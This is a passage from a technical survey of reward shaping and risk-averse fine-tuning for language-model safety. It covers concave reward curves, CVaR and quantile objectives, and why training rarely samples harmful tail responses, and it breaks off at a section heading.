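An outside test was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on several versions of the same reward. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a general chat benchmark, to compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. After a correction for length, the model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons and the one trained on the log-sigmoid reward won 47.6%. The log-sigmoid prevented a collapse but left the model slightly worse than before this training. The model trained on a plain sigmoid of the centred reward, σ(r − r_ref), won 70.8%.

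Fu and colleagues used the same KL coefficient of 0.005 for every reward in this comparison, so the policies may have ended up at very different distances from the reference. The raw reward can pull a policy a long way under such a weak penalty, and in a separate test its policy's win rate improved when they raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The sigmoid's advantage over the raw reward also shrank under GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt instead of using a separate model to predict rewards, as PPO does. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit under PPO comes from keeping that model stable. To that extent, the sigmoid makes training more stable rather than giving it a better target.

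### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues steepen the bottom of the scale as well as flattening the top. They named their transformation after the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe plausible utility functions. Under these conditions each additional unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and the slope is infinite at zero consumption and falls towards zero as consumption grows. For a reward r, the transformation is

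u(r) = k(r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

u(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1−c) − 1)/(1 − c) if r > τ,

with log(r − τ + 1) as the second formula when c = 1. The cut-off τ is the lowest satisfactory reward, k is the slope below it, and c controls how fast further gains above it lose value. With k = 1, c = 0 and τ = 0, the formula returns the raw reward. Despite the name, the slope at the bottom stays at k instead of growing without limit. With a cut-off of zero, a fall in reward from −4 to −8 costs exactly as much as a fall from 0 to −4.

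Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their policies and separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models from a version of Gemma 2B that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They trained a baseline policy on the sum of the two raw rewards. For the other policy, they transformed only the harmlessness reward. They tried 24 combinations of the three parameters on validation data and chose k = 2, c = 1 and τ = 0, the curve in the worked example. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then judged pairs of responses from the two policies.

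The judge preferred the transformed policy on harmlessness at a rate of 0.61, counting each tie as half a win. The 75% win rate excludes ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons, so the transformed policy was more harmless in about 34% of all comparisons and less harmless in about 11%. The preference rate on helpfulness was 0.52, so the policy became more harmless without becoming less helpful. A workshop version from May 2026 reports the same figures.

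The results for other parameters are harder to explain. The table shows preference rates against the baseline on the test data, all with τ = 0.

| Slope below cut-off, k | Curvature above, c | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Raising k from 2 to 3 made the policy less harmless according to the judge, and with c = 0 it did much worse than the baseline, even though the closed-form solution predicts that a steeper slope at the bottom will make badly scored responses rarer. The policy in the second row became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties, although flattening the top of the harmlessness scale should leave more room for helpfulness. Chance differences between training runs and errors in the reward models may partly explain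 why these policies did not behave as the formula predicts.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also kept the KL coefficient β at 0.2 throughout, so they did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Their baseline shows signs of having moved too far from the reference model. When asked about food and culture, it replied with a few pleasantries, a smiley and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. A larger β might have fixed this without a concave reward, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward's shape from the effect of staying closer to the reference model.

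### Buying harm with helpfulness

Applying a concave function to the total reward changes the gaps between responses' rewards. Applying one to each component before adding can also change which response gets the higher reward, and this is the most practical argument for concavity. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who asks how to escape from a county jail. One response recommends destroying the building along with the people in it, and another mentions a broken window and adds a warning. If the violent response scores higher on helpfulness, the two can have the same total reward.

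The violent response might, for example, have a harmlessness reward of −4 and a helpfulness reward of 6, while the milder one has a reward of 1 on each. Both totals are 2, so training on the sum, or on any curve applied to it, does not change the odds between them. Applying the Inada curve to harmlessness alone changes the totals to −2 for the violent response and 1.69 for the milder one. With β = 1, training on these totals divides the odds of the violent response relative to the milder one by 40. Applying the curve to both components divides those odds by about 1,700.

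The choice of which components to curve also determines how much helpfulness it takes to offset harm. If only harmlessness is curved, as in the Gemma experiment, the violent response would need a helpfulness reward of 9.7 to match the milder one again. If both are curved, it would need more than 11,000. With the log-sigmoid curve, no helpfulness reward would be enough, because a transformed helpfulness reward can never exceed zero. If both reference rewards are zero, the violent response scores below −4 however helpful it is, while the milder one scores −0.63.

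The same problem has reappeared in newer training methods in which a judge model marks each response against a checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the usual weighted sum, a response that misses a critical item can recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with this by setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two or more, so additional items cannot make up for these failures.

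*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5 as h × s, where h rates helpfulness and s rates compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A response that severely violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward if it includes an explanation and safe alternatives, because these count towards h.

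On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than the earlier model o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts of ambiguous intent and by 10 on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method was safer on the ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the rest, again with less severe failures. The method changed the supervised examples as well as the reward, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the product reward.

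### Training against the worst of several samples

A malicious user can ask the same question many times and keep the worst answer. Balashankar and colleagues studied an objective for this case that considers several responses together, and found that a per-response reward is enough to solve it.

They draw N responses from the trained policy and N from the reference policy, then measure how often the trained policy's lowest-scoring response beats the reference policy's lowest-scoring response. The objective is this worst-of-N win rate minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning, which scores one response at a time, can reach the same optimum with some transformed reward. The proof also covers other ways of selecting a response from several samples.

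Balashankar and colleagues then looked for a usable reward curve over q, the share of reference responses that a response beats. In numerical calculations, −e^(−5q) came close to the best possible curve for N = 2, and −e^(−10q) for N = 4. The second curve is so concave that it is about 22,000 times as steep at q = 0 as at q = 1. When they used it to train a PaLM 2 model for harmlessness, the worst-of-N win rate was up to 5% higher than with the best competing method.

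This result is the best theoretical support available for the view that applying a concave curve to the reward is enough, because it starts from an objective about the worst of several responses and derives a score for each one. However, the score generally depends on the reward model, the reference policy and how the user picks among samples, so it is not a fixed function of the raw reward. The equations that define it also involve the optimal policy.

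### Win rates and reward floors

The experiments so far measure typical quality much better than they measure rare harm. If a policy gives a harmful response once in 1,000 samples, a new curve that eliminates it can raise the policy's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of the harmlessness preference rate for the Inada curve is about one percentage point, so such an improvement would be too small to detect. The appendix to the Inada work contains more preference rates and win rates, but no estimate of how often either policy produces something dangerous. OpenAI's results also concern frequent failures, since human reviewers rated only 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses to a set of difficult prompts as safe.

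Wang and colleagues come closest to providing evidence about the tail. They plot the rewards of responses from policies with about the same KL, and the policies trained with the transformed reward produce fewer responses with very low scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Plots in the appendix show the same pattern at other KL levels. The closed-form solution predicts this pattern. But the scores come from the same small reward model that supplied the training signal, and a histogram of sampled rewards gives little information about responses that occur once in 10,000 samples or less often.

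The worst-of-N method distinguishes poorly among the lowest-scoring responses. Balashankar and colleagues estimate q from 100 reference responses per prompt, so a response that scores below all 100 gets q = 0, whether it is merely clumsy or contains instructions for a weapon. The calibration therefore removes the distinction that a steep curve is supposed to use.

A related difficulty affects every reward with a lowest possible value. If u always lies between L and U, the closed-form solution cannot reduce the probability of any response below

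π_ref(y|x) × exp(−(U − L)/β).

OpenAI's multiplicative reward lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.2 training could make a harmful response at most 148 times rarer. Reducing a harmful response's frequency from one in 1,000 to one in 100 million would require β below about 0.087. The reward is also zero for both a catastrophic answer and a safe but useless one, so training does not favor the safe one.

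Lowering β gets below the floor, but it also magnifies the effect of every other difference in reward, which moves the policy further from the reference policy. This is a problem for the plain sigmoid, which did best in Fu and colleagues' test but isn't concave, because it flattens below the reference reward as well as above it. In the three-response example, with a reference reward of zero and β lowered until the KL is 0.10, the sigmoid leaves 0.2% harm, more than twice as much as the raw reward.

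## The case for measuring risk across sampled responses

Per-response shaping averages the utilities of separate responses, so many good responses can make up for a rare terrible one. A concave curve limits how much each good response contributes, but the contributions still add up. Training on a risk measure is meant to prevent this by making the objective depend mainly on the policy's worst responses.

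### Two policies and a rare failure

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies for one prompt. Policy P gives a response with reward 3 in 99.9% of samples and a response with reward −5 in the remaining 0.1%. Policy Q always gives a response with reward 2. The Inada curve that did best on Gemma turns rewards of 3, 2 and −5 into utilities of 1.386, 1.099 and −10, so policy P has an expected utility of

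0.999 × 1.386 + 0.001 × (−10) ≈ 1.37,

against 1.10 for policy Q. Expected utility therefore favours P, even though P fails once in 1,000 samples.

CVaR, the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses, reverses the choice if α is 0.1%. The worst 0.1% of P's responses all have reward −5, so P's CVaR is −5 and Q's is 2. At α = 1%, however, the worst responses from P include nine good ones for every bad one, and P's CVaR is

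(0.001 × (−5) + 0.009 × 3) / 0.01 = 2.2.

CVaR now also ranks P higher. The two policies tie at α = 0.8%, which is eight times the probability of the bad response, because the drop from 3 to −5 is eight times the drop from 3 to 2. If the bad response had a probability of one in a million, CVaR would rank P higher only if α were below eight in a million.

A defender of reward curves could point out that the example shows only that this curve is too flat at the bottom. But the slope also has to match how rare the harm is.

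| Probability of the bad response | CVaR prefers Q if α is below | The curve prefers Q if its bottom slope is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 57 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0008% | about 57,500 |

Both methods therefore require a rough idea of how rare the harm is. But α is easier to interpret because it is a share of the responses, while a slope of 57,500 is hard to justify except by working backwards from the result.

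A very small α also has a drawback. At α = 0.1%, CVaR leaves out the 99.9% of samples in which P does well, so a policy that always gives a response with reward −4.9 would score higher than P, even though few users would want such a policy.

The choice between P and Q also assumes that the developer can't have P's good responses without its bad one. In the closed-form solution, training can lower the probability of a single response and leave the rest nearly unchanged, and a policy that always earns 3 beats both P and Q on every criterion. The choice is more realistic when one general tendency, such as answering medical questions in detail, produces both the good responses and the rare bad one. The same parameters produce all of a network's responses, so training may have to strengthen or weaken the tendency as a whole.

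### The average-cost constraint in Safe RLHF

Researchers have raised the same objection to Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and co-authors published in 2023. Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It then maximises the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost below a threshold.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object that harmless responses can offset harmful ones in this average, and that the method needs two learned models instead of one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, add that the average is only one statistic of the cost distribution and can hide a heavy tail. They set the Safe RLHF threshold at −10 in their experiments. A policy would meet that threshold if 99% of its responses had a cost of −12 and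 1% had a cost of +150, because the average would be about −10.4.

This objection is sound if the constraint is meant as a guarantee, but it is weaker as a criticism of the policy that training aims for. Safe RLHF enforces its constraint by subtracting a multiple of the cost from each response's reward. In the closed-form solution, this would make a response with a cost of +150 extremely unlikely, so the policy just described would be far from optimal. But imperfect training could leave such responses in place while the average cost was acceptable, and the method would then not increase the penalty.

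### Training on the worst responses in a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues were the first in this line of work to train a language model on CVaR. Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, changes which responses the ordinary algorithm learns from:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text produces the starting policy, which also serves as the reference policy.
2. In each iteration, the policy writes one response to each of 128 prompts, and a fixed reward model scores them.
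3. The program sorts the responses by return and keeps only those with the lowest returns.
4. PPO updates the policy on the responses that remain.

The program trains on the whole batch for the first 30 iterations, because a policy trained only on its failures would get few examples of successful responses. It then starts discarding the better responses, and the share it keeps falls at a steady rate until it reaches α. In the film-review task, with α = 40%, it reached its final selection of 52 responses at iteration 185 of 194. In a task on toxic comments, with α = 20%, it reached 26 responses at iteration 274 of 288. Most of the training therefore used a milder risk level than the reported α.

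The procedure also only approximates CVaR. The standard CVaR gradient weights each selected response by how far its return falls below the threshold, so it only makes those responses less likely. But PPO compares the selected responses' returns with predicted returns, and makes the responses whose returns exceed the prediction more likely. Because each batch holds one response per prompt, the procedure also selects for difficult prompts as much as for unlucky samples.

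Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, or continue a Wikipedia comment or a passage of web text without toxic language. They also ran the film-review task on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on the test prompts whose own text scored worst. The scores are raw outputs of sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and higher is better.

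| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The risk-averse policy did best on every task. On the film reviews with GPT-2, the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, so the improvement of 0.72 is not much larger than the variation between runs. The toxicity results varied far less, with standard deviations below 0.08. The GPT-J comparison used only one run, which covered 70% of the training data and took a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy to save memory.

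Training for caution made the models slightly less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 on GPT-J. But the average reward across all test prompts also rose, from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text and from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on film reviews.

This result is puzzling because ordinary RLHF is supposed to maximise the average reward. If another method achieves a higher average, either the ordinary run stopped short of its optimum or the other policy moved further from the reference. Both runs adjusted β towards the same target for KL divergence, but the controller could change β by only about 0.26% per iteration, too slowly to guarantee that the policies ended up equally far from the reference. The higher perplexity suggests that the risk-averse policy moved further. The model may also learn more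 from hard prompts than from easy ones. In either case, some of the improvement may have little to do with risk aversion.

Each score in these experiments is an average over hostile prompts, with one response to each. The experiments therefore measure how the model responds to hostile prompts, but not how often it would give a rare harmful response if the same prompt were sampled many times.

### A learned threshold and an adjustable risk level

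*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the responses to each prompt separately. During training, the policy generates 32 responses per prompt, and the objective is the average KL-penalized reward of the worst fraction α. This brings the method much closer to targeting the tail of the response distribution. It also addresses a practical limitation of Risk-Averse RLHF, which needs a new training run for every risk level.

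Liu and colleagues use the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, in which the best threshold η is the value at risk, instead of sorting the responses and discarding the best ones. A small neural network predicts η from the prompt and α. If α is 0.1, each response above the predicted threshold raises the prediction by one unit during training, and each response below it lowers the prediction by nine. These changes cancel out when one response in ten falls below the threshold.

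The policy then trains on a score for each response:

η − (η − reward)₊ / α.

With a threshold of η = 2 and α = 0.1, responses with rewards of 2 and 5 both score 2, while a response with a reward of 1 scores −8. At any given point in training, this applies a concave curve to each response separately, but the curve bends at the threshold, which moves as the policy changes. If every response to a prompt improves, the threshold rises too, so training still focuses on whichever responses are now the worst. With a fixed curve that is steeper below zero, no response falls on the steeper part once all the rewards are above zero.

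Liu and colleagues make the risk level adjustable by giving α to the policy as a second input. They freeze the original model and add five small sets of changes to its attention layers, and another network converts α into a mixture of the five. This increases the smallest model's parameter count by about 1%. They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the levels in between. Describing the desired level in the prompt instead, using the same parameters for every α, worked less well.

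They used Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with open weights. For each test prompt, they drew 64 responses and averaged the rewards of the worst ones. The table shows results for the smallest model on two tasks. The harmlessness task uses questions from the Safe RLHF project, and its score is the cost model's output with the sign reversed. The film-review score is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment.

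| Policy | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Single adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The harmlessness scores support the case for a risk measure. Training at α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, left the worst fifth of responses 2.9 points below where training at α = 0.1 left them. The standard deviation over five runs was only about 0.2. Focusing on the worst responses did not hurt broader performance here, since the policy trained at α = 0.1 also did better over the worst 80%. The adjustable policy, set to α = 0.2 for the worst fifth and 0.8 for the worst 80%, slightly outscored both.

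On film reviews, the more cautious policy had lower typical performance, but the difference could easily be chance. Over the worst 80% of responses, the policy trained at α = 0.1 averaged 0.79 and the one trained at α = 0.9 averaged 0.89, with standard deviations of about 0.25. The 0.89 is also hard to reconcile with the same policy's average of 0.69 over the worst 60% of its responses. If both averages describe the same set of responses, those between the 60% and 80% marks must average 1.49, which is impossible because the scores are probabilities.

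The results for larger models raise a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues report 20 harmlessness scores for fixed-level policies at each model size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's scores are all exactly 0.05 higher than the smallest model's corresponding scores, and Llama's are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. If separate training runs vary by about 0.2, the gaps between their scores should not be this uniform. Until another group repeats the experiments, the larger models add little to the evidence from the smallest one.

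Liu and colleagues ran two further tests of the adjustable policy. When they kept the evaluation at the worst 20% of responses and changed only the α they gave the model, its harmlessness score fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 6.12 at α = 0.46, so the setting does control how harmless the worst responses are. They also used Gemma 4, which had played no part in training, to compare the adjustable policy with policies trained for one specific risk level. Gemma 4 rated the specialized policies better in 52% to 56% of harmlessness comparisons, a modest disadvantage in return for needing only one model.

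Sample responses illustrate the effect of α. One prompt asks for help making a poison to kill the user's boss. At α = 0.2, the 2.8-billion-parameter model refuses and suggests talking to the boss or looking for another job, and the reward is 4.53. At α = 0.8, it also refuses at first, but then says that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt, and the reward is −2.29.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly evaluated the policies with the same kind of learned scores they had trained on, without human judges. They also have no method for choosing α in a real deployment, and note that other fields generally set it by regulation or by trying several values. Making α adjustable also creates a new risk, because someone could raise it to make a deployed model less cautious. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers keep α within a tested range in high-stakes applications.

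### Targets for quantiles

CVaR controls the average of the tail, but a developer may prefer to set a limit at a particular quantile, which is the reward that a given share of responses fall at or below. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called Quantile-Guided Alignment. The user specifies how much to improve any quantile, for one reward or for several at once, and the method adds terms to the ordinary RLHF reward to enforce these targets. In experiments on conversation and code generation, it improved the chosen tails while maintaining overall performance.

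An added reward can enforce a quantile target. Requiring the lowest 0.1% quantile to be at least −4 means requiring that no more than 0.1% of responses score below −4. This limits a probability, which is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A developer can therefore enforce the limit by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that scores below −4, and increasing the penalty until few enough responses do. Once the right penalty is known, the method scores each response separately, using a reward that has a step where a concave curve would have a bend.

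A limit of this kind is the closest of the risk measures proposed so far to the definition of tail-safe, which also bounds a probability. But like value at risk, it controls how often the policy fails, not how severe the failures are.

Quantiles can also help with a model that is already trained. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate a model without access to its internals. Their method keeps a chosen weighted average of the quantiles of the model's losses within a limit, with high confidence. A guarantee about automatic scores is of little use if people would judge the worst responses differently, so the method also corrects for disagreement between human judges and the automatic scorer.

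### Constraining the whole cost distribution

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), keeps the two models of Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the cost distributions of the trained and reference policies. Ideally, the trained policy's cost would be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile. Its median response would then be at least as harmless as the reference's, and the same would hold at the 99th percentile of cost. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

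Dominance is hard to optimise directly, so RAD measures the improvement at each quantile and adds the improvements up:

∫₀¹ w(q) × (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ.

Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) are the costs at quantile q under the reference policy and the trained policy, w(q) is the weight on that quantile, and κ is the required total, which the experiments set at 10. Equal weights give the average cost, and weights on only the top tenth of costs give CVaR at α = 0.1. Weights that rise gradually towards the highest costs give other spectral risk measures.

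The formula counts only improvements, so a policy can meet the constraint without dominating the reference. Suppose the weights are equal and the trained policy's cost is 20 lower than the reference's throughout the lower half of the distribution, but 50 higher throughout the upper half. The total is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which meets the constraint, although the tail is worse and the average cost has risen by 15. Chittepu and colleagues recognise that their guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, and report that such deteriorations usually shrink towards zero during training.

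In each training step, the program samples responses, sorts their costs and compares them with the reference policy's costs. A method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another, smooths the comparison so that the program can calculate how much a small change at each quantile would help. Each response then gets a bonus for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. With CVaR weights, a response gets the full bonus unless its cost is above the 90th percentile, in which case it loses part or all of it. The bonus therefore depends on the policy's other responses, which a fixed curve can't take into account. However, apart from the effect of the smoothing, responses get no bonus for quantiles where the policy is already worse than the reference, so the constraint doesn't correct those quantiles.

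Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmfulness judgments. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the cost model rated 55% of its responses as safe. Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The table gives the results for four versions of RAD, with standard deviations over three runs. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each version's responses less harmful, equally harmful or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts.

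| Weights on the cost distribution | Safe responses | Win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Near the 90th percentile only | 88% ± 10 | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Top tenth (CVaR) | 97% ± 0 | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% ± 1 | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The improvement came from emphasising the tail. Weighting the whole distribution equally was no better than Safe RLHF, and concentrating on one percentile was less reliable. This comparison between versions of RAD is more informative than the one with Safe RLHF, because Safe RLHF used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF was smaller than the variation between runs.

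The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though it had a lower cost in the worst tenth and fewer unsafe responses. This is good evidence for the original objection to averages. Under a constraint on the average, a policy can offset unsafe responses by making safe ones look even safer to the cost model, which doesn't benefit users. However, the CVaR version won fewer comparisons on helpfulness than Safe RLHF did. The version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and almost as safe as the CVaR version.

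### Risk levels of one in ten and harms of one in a million

All this evidence comes from mild risk levels. Chaudhary and colleagues trained at α = 40% and 20% in their main experiments, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Chittepu and colleagues went below 10%. These levels suit failures that occur in several percent of responses, as they often did with these small models. They have little effect on a much rarer harm, because at α = 10% CVaR gives a bad response at most ten times its weight in a plain average.

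In the example of policies P and Q, suppose the bad response occurs once in a million samples. The average reward would favour Q only if the bad response scored a million points below the good one. CVaR at α = 10% would still require a gap of 100,000 points. With the actual gap of 8 points, P's CVaR is 2.9999, so the objective barely penalises the harm.

The published experiments also cannot simply switch to a lower risk level α. The worst 10% of 32 training responses is about three responses, and even with the 64 responses that Liu and colleagues drew for evaluation, the worst 1% cannot be distinguished from the single worst response. Their guarantee for untrained risk levels covers only those between the lowest and highest levels used in training, and their bound on the squared error of the threshold's gradient grows in proportion to 1/α². If α were one in a million, a developer would need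 to sample a million responses to a single prompt to expect one in the tail.

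## The case that training seldom sees the tail

The shortage of tail samples that limits CVaR training also limits training on a fixed concave curve. Whatever the objective, the algorithm adjusts the policy using responses the policy has just produced. If the policy gives a harmful response once in 100,000 draws, almost none of those responses are harmful.

### What a policy gradient learns from

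PPO and related algorithms are policy gradient methods. They sample responses from the current policy, and for each response they compute

(u(r(x, y)) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y|x).

The second factor is the direction of parameter change that makes response y more likely. The baseline is often the average utility of the other responses to the same prompt. The update makes responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Responses the policy didn't produce don't enter the calculation.

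*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that training directly lowers the probability of a low-reward response only when it samples that response. Otherwise, the probability can fall because other responses become more likely, or because similar responses become less likely and the change carries over. The first effect is weak. If an excellent response rises from 10% to 50%, the probability of every other response falls by 44%, but the odds between a harmful response and an ordinary one stay the same.

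If a harmful response has a probability of one in 100,000 and training draws 64 responses each time it reaches the prompt, the harmful response appears about once in 1,560 visits. Real training runs may reach a prompt only a few times. In their longest runs on a small model, Zhao and colleagues went through their prompts four times and drew five responses per prompt each time. With those 20 draws, the chance of ever sampling this harmful response is one in 5,000.

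A steeper curve makes the update larger when the harmful response appears, but doesn't make that response appear more often. It also adds noise. Suppose the harmful response appears once in 100,000 samples, the utilities of ordinary responses have a variance of 1, and the harmful response's utility is lower by 1,000. The harmful response then lowers the average utility by only 0.01 but adds about 10 to the variance. In practice, most batches don't contain the harmful response, and the occasional batch that does produces a very large update. Doubling the gap in utility doubles both the average signal from the harmful response and its random variation, so the signal is no easier to detect.

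Even with perfect averages, progress slows as the harm becomes rarer. Consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for each of many responses and no KL penalty. The logarithm of the harmful response's probability p falls at a rate of about gap × p, which gives

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + gap × t,

where t is the number of updates times the step size. Going from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 takes t = 9,000/gap, and the next factor of ten takes 90,000/gap. In the closed-form solution, doubling the gap squares the factor by which training reduces the odds of harm. In a run of fixed length under this formula, it can at most halve the remaining probability. The large reductions that a steep curve promises are properties of the target, and a policy gradient may take a very long time to get there.

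*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) cites proofs that policy gradients can need exponentially many steps to converge, and that the gradient for a language model becomes small when the rewards of its samples vary little. It also analyzes a case with three outcomes, in which ordinary methods can get stuck near an undesirable one, while a logarithmic objective keeps the gradient from vanishing. The shape of an objective can therefore affect how fast a model learns as well as where it ends up. But this remedy is for a model that has settled on a bad outcome rather than one that produces it once in 100,000 draws.

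### Estimating CVaR from samples

Researchers in risk-averse reinforcement learning met the same difficulty years before anyone applied CVaR to language models. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient that most later methods use. For a policy's responses to one prompt, it is

∇CVaR_α = average of (r − η) × ∇ log π(y|x) over responses with r ≤ η.

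To estimate the CVaR gradient, a program draws N samples, sorts them by reward, takes the reward at position αN as the threshold η, and averages over the samples at or below it. Tamar and colleagues show that an ordinary policy gradient on the worst samples can have an arbitrarily large error if η is not subtracted from the rewards, however many samples the program draws. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that this difference matters for language models. At fixed risk levels, their gradient-based CVaR training usually did better than Risk-Averse RLHF, which keeps only the worst responses.

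The estimate uses only αN samples, so it becomes noisy when α is small. Tamar and colleagues tested it on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. At α = 5%, with 1,000 games per update, the program learned to avoid deep wells, which can earn high scores but risk ending the game. Its worst scores improved, but its average score fell. At α = 1%, with 200 games per update, the estimate used only two games each time. Sampling bad games more often, with a correction for the oversampling, more than doubled the speed of learning.

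*A Stochastic Primal-Dual Method for Optimization with Conditional Value at Risk Constraints* (2019) confirms the general pattern, since the number of samples its method needs grows with the degree of risk aversion. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) gets more out of the same data by estimating quantiles from every sample instead of only those in the tail. This speeds up learning considerably in its test problems, but it cannot provide information about a failure that does not appear in any sample.

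### Blindness to success

Discarding the best samples can also stop learning altogether. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this blindness to success and demonstrate it with a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a zone where a guard is on duty in 20% of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. The short path has the best average return, but the long path has the best CVaR at α = 5%.

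The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%. Usually, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the target, so they all returned −32. The threshold η was then also −32, r − η was zero for each of these episodes, and the gradient vanished.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that more data hardly helps. If a share β′ > α of episodes has the same lowest return, the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most n × exp(−2N(β′ − α)²). With α = 5%, β′ = 25% and N = 400, that probability is below one in 10 million for a million updates. Larger batches make escape even less likely.

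A language model could get stuck in the same way if its reward has a floor. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, for example, is zero for every severe violation. If 15% of the responses to a prompt earn zero and α is 10%, the whole tail earns zero, and the CVaR gradient leaves out the 85% of responses that the model could learn to do better from.

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first starts training with all the episodes and gradually lowers the risk level, reaching α after 80% of the updates. Chaudhary and colleagues use a similar schedule for Risk-Averse RLHF. The second remedy is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as a guard who charges a lot, and creates them more often. In the maze, the agent took the short path when trained with the gradual schedule alone, and training with the sampler alone ignored successful episodes. The agent learned the long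 path only when the two remedies were combined.

The combination also worked in a driving game with α = 1%, where the car ahead braked hard in 0.2% of its decisions. It reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that occurred under a policy trained on the average. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than that policy.

The sampler needs something in the environment to adjust. A simulator has a setting for how often guards appear, but when a language model answers a fixed prompt, all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. Using more dangerous prompts helps with the prompt tail, but reaching the response tail of a given prompt requires another way to draw bad responses.

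### Drawing samples from a worse model

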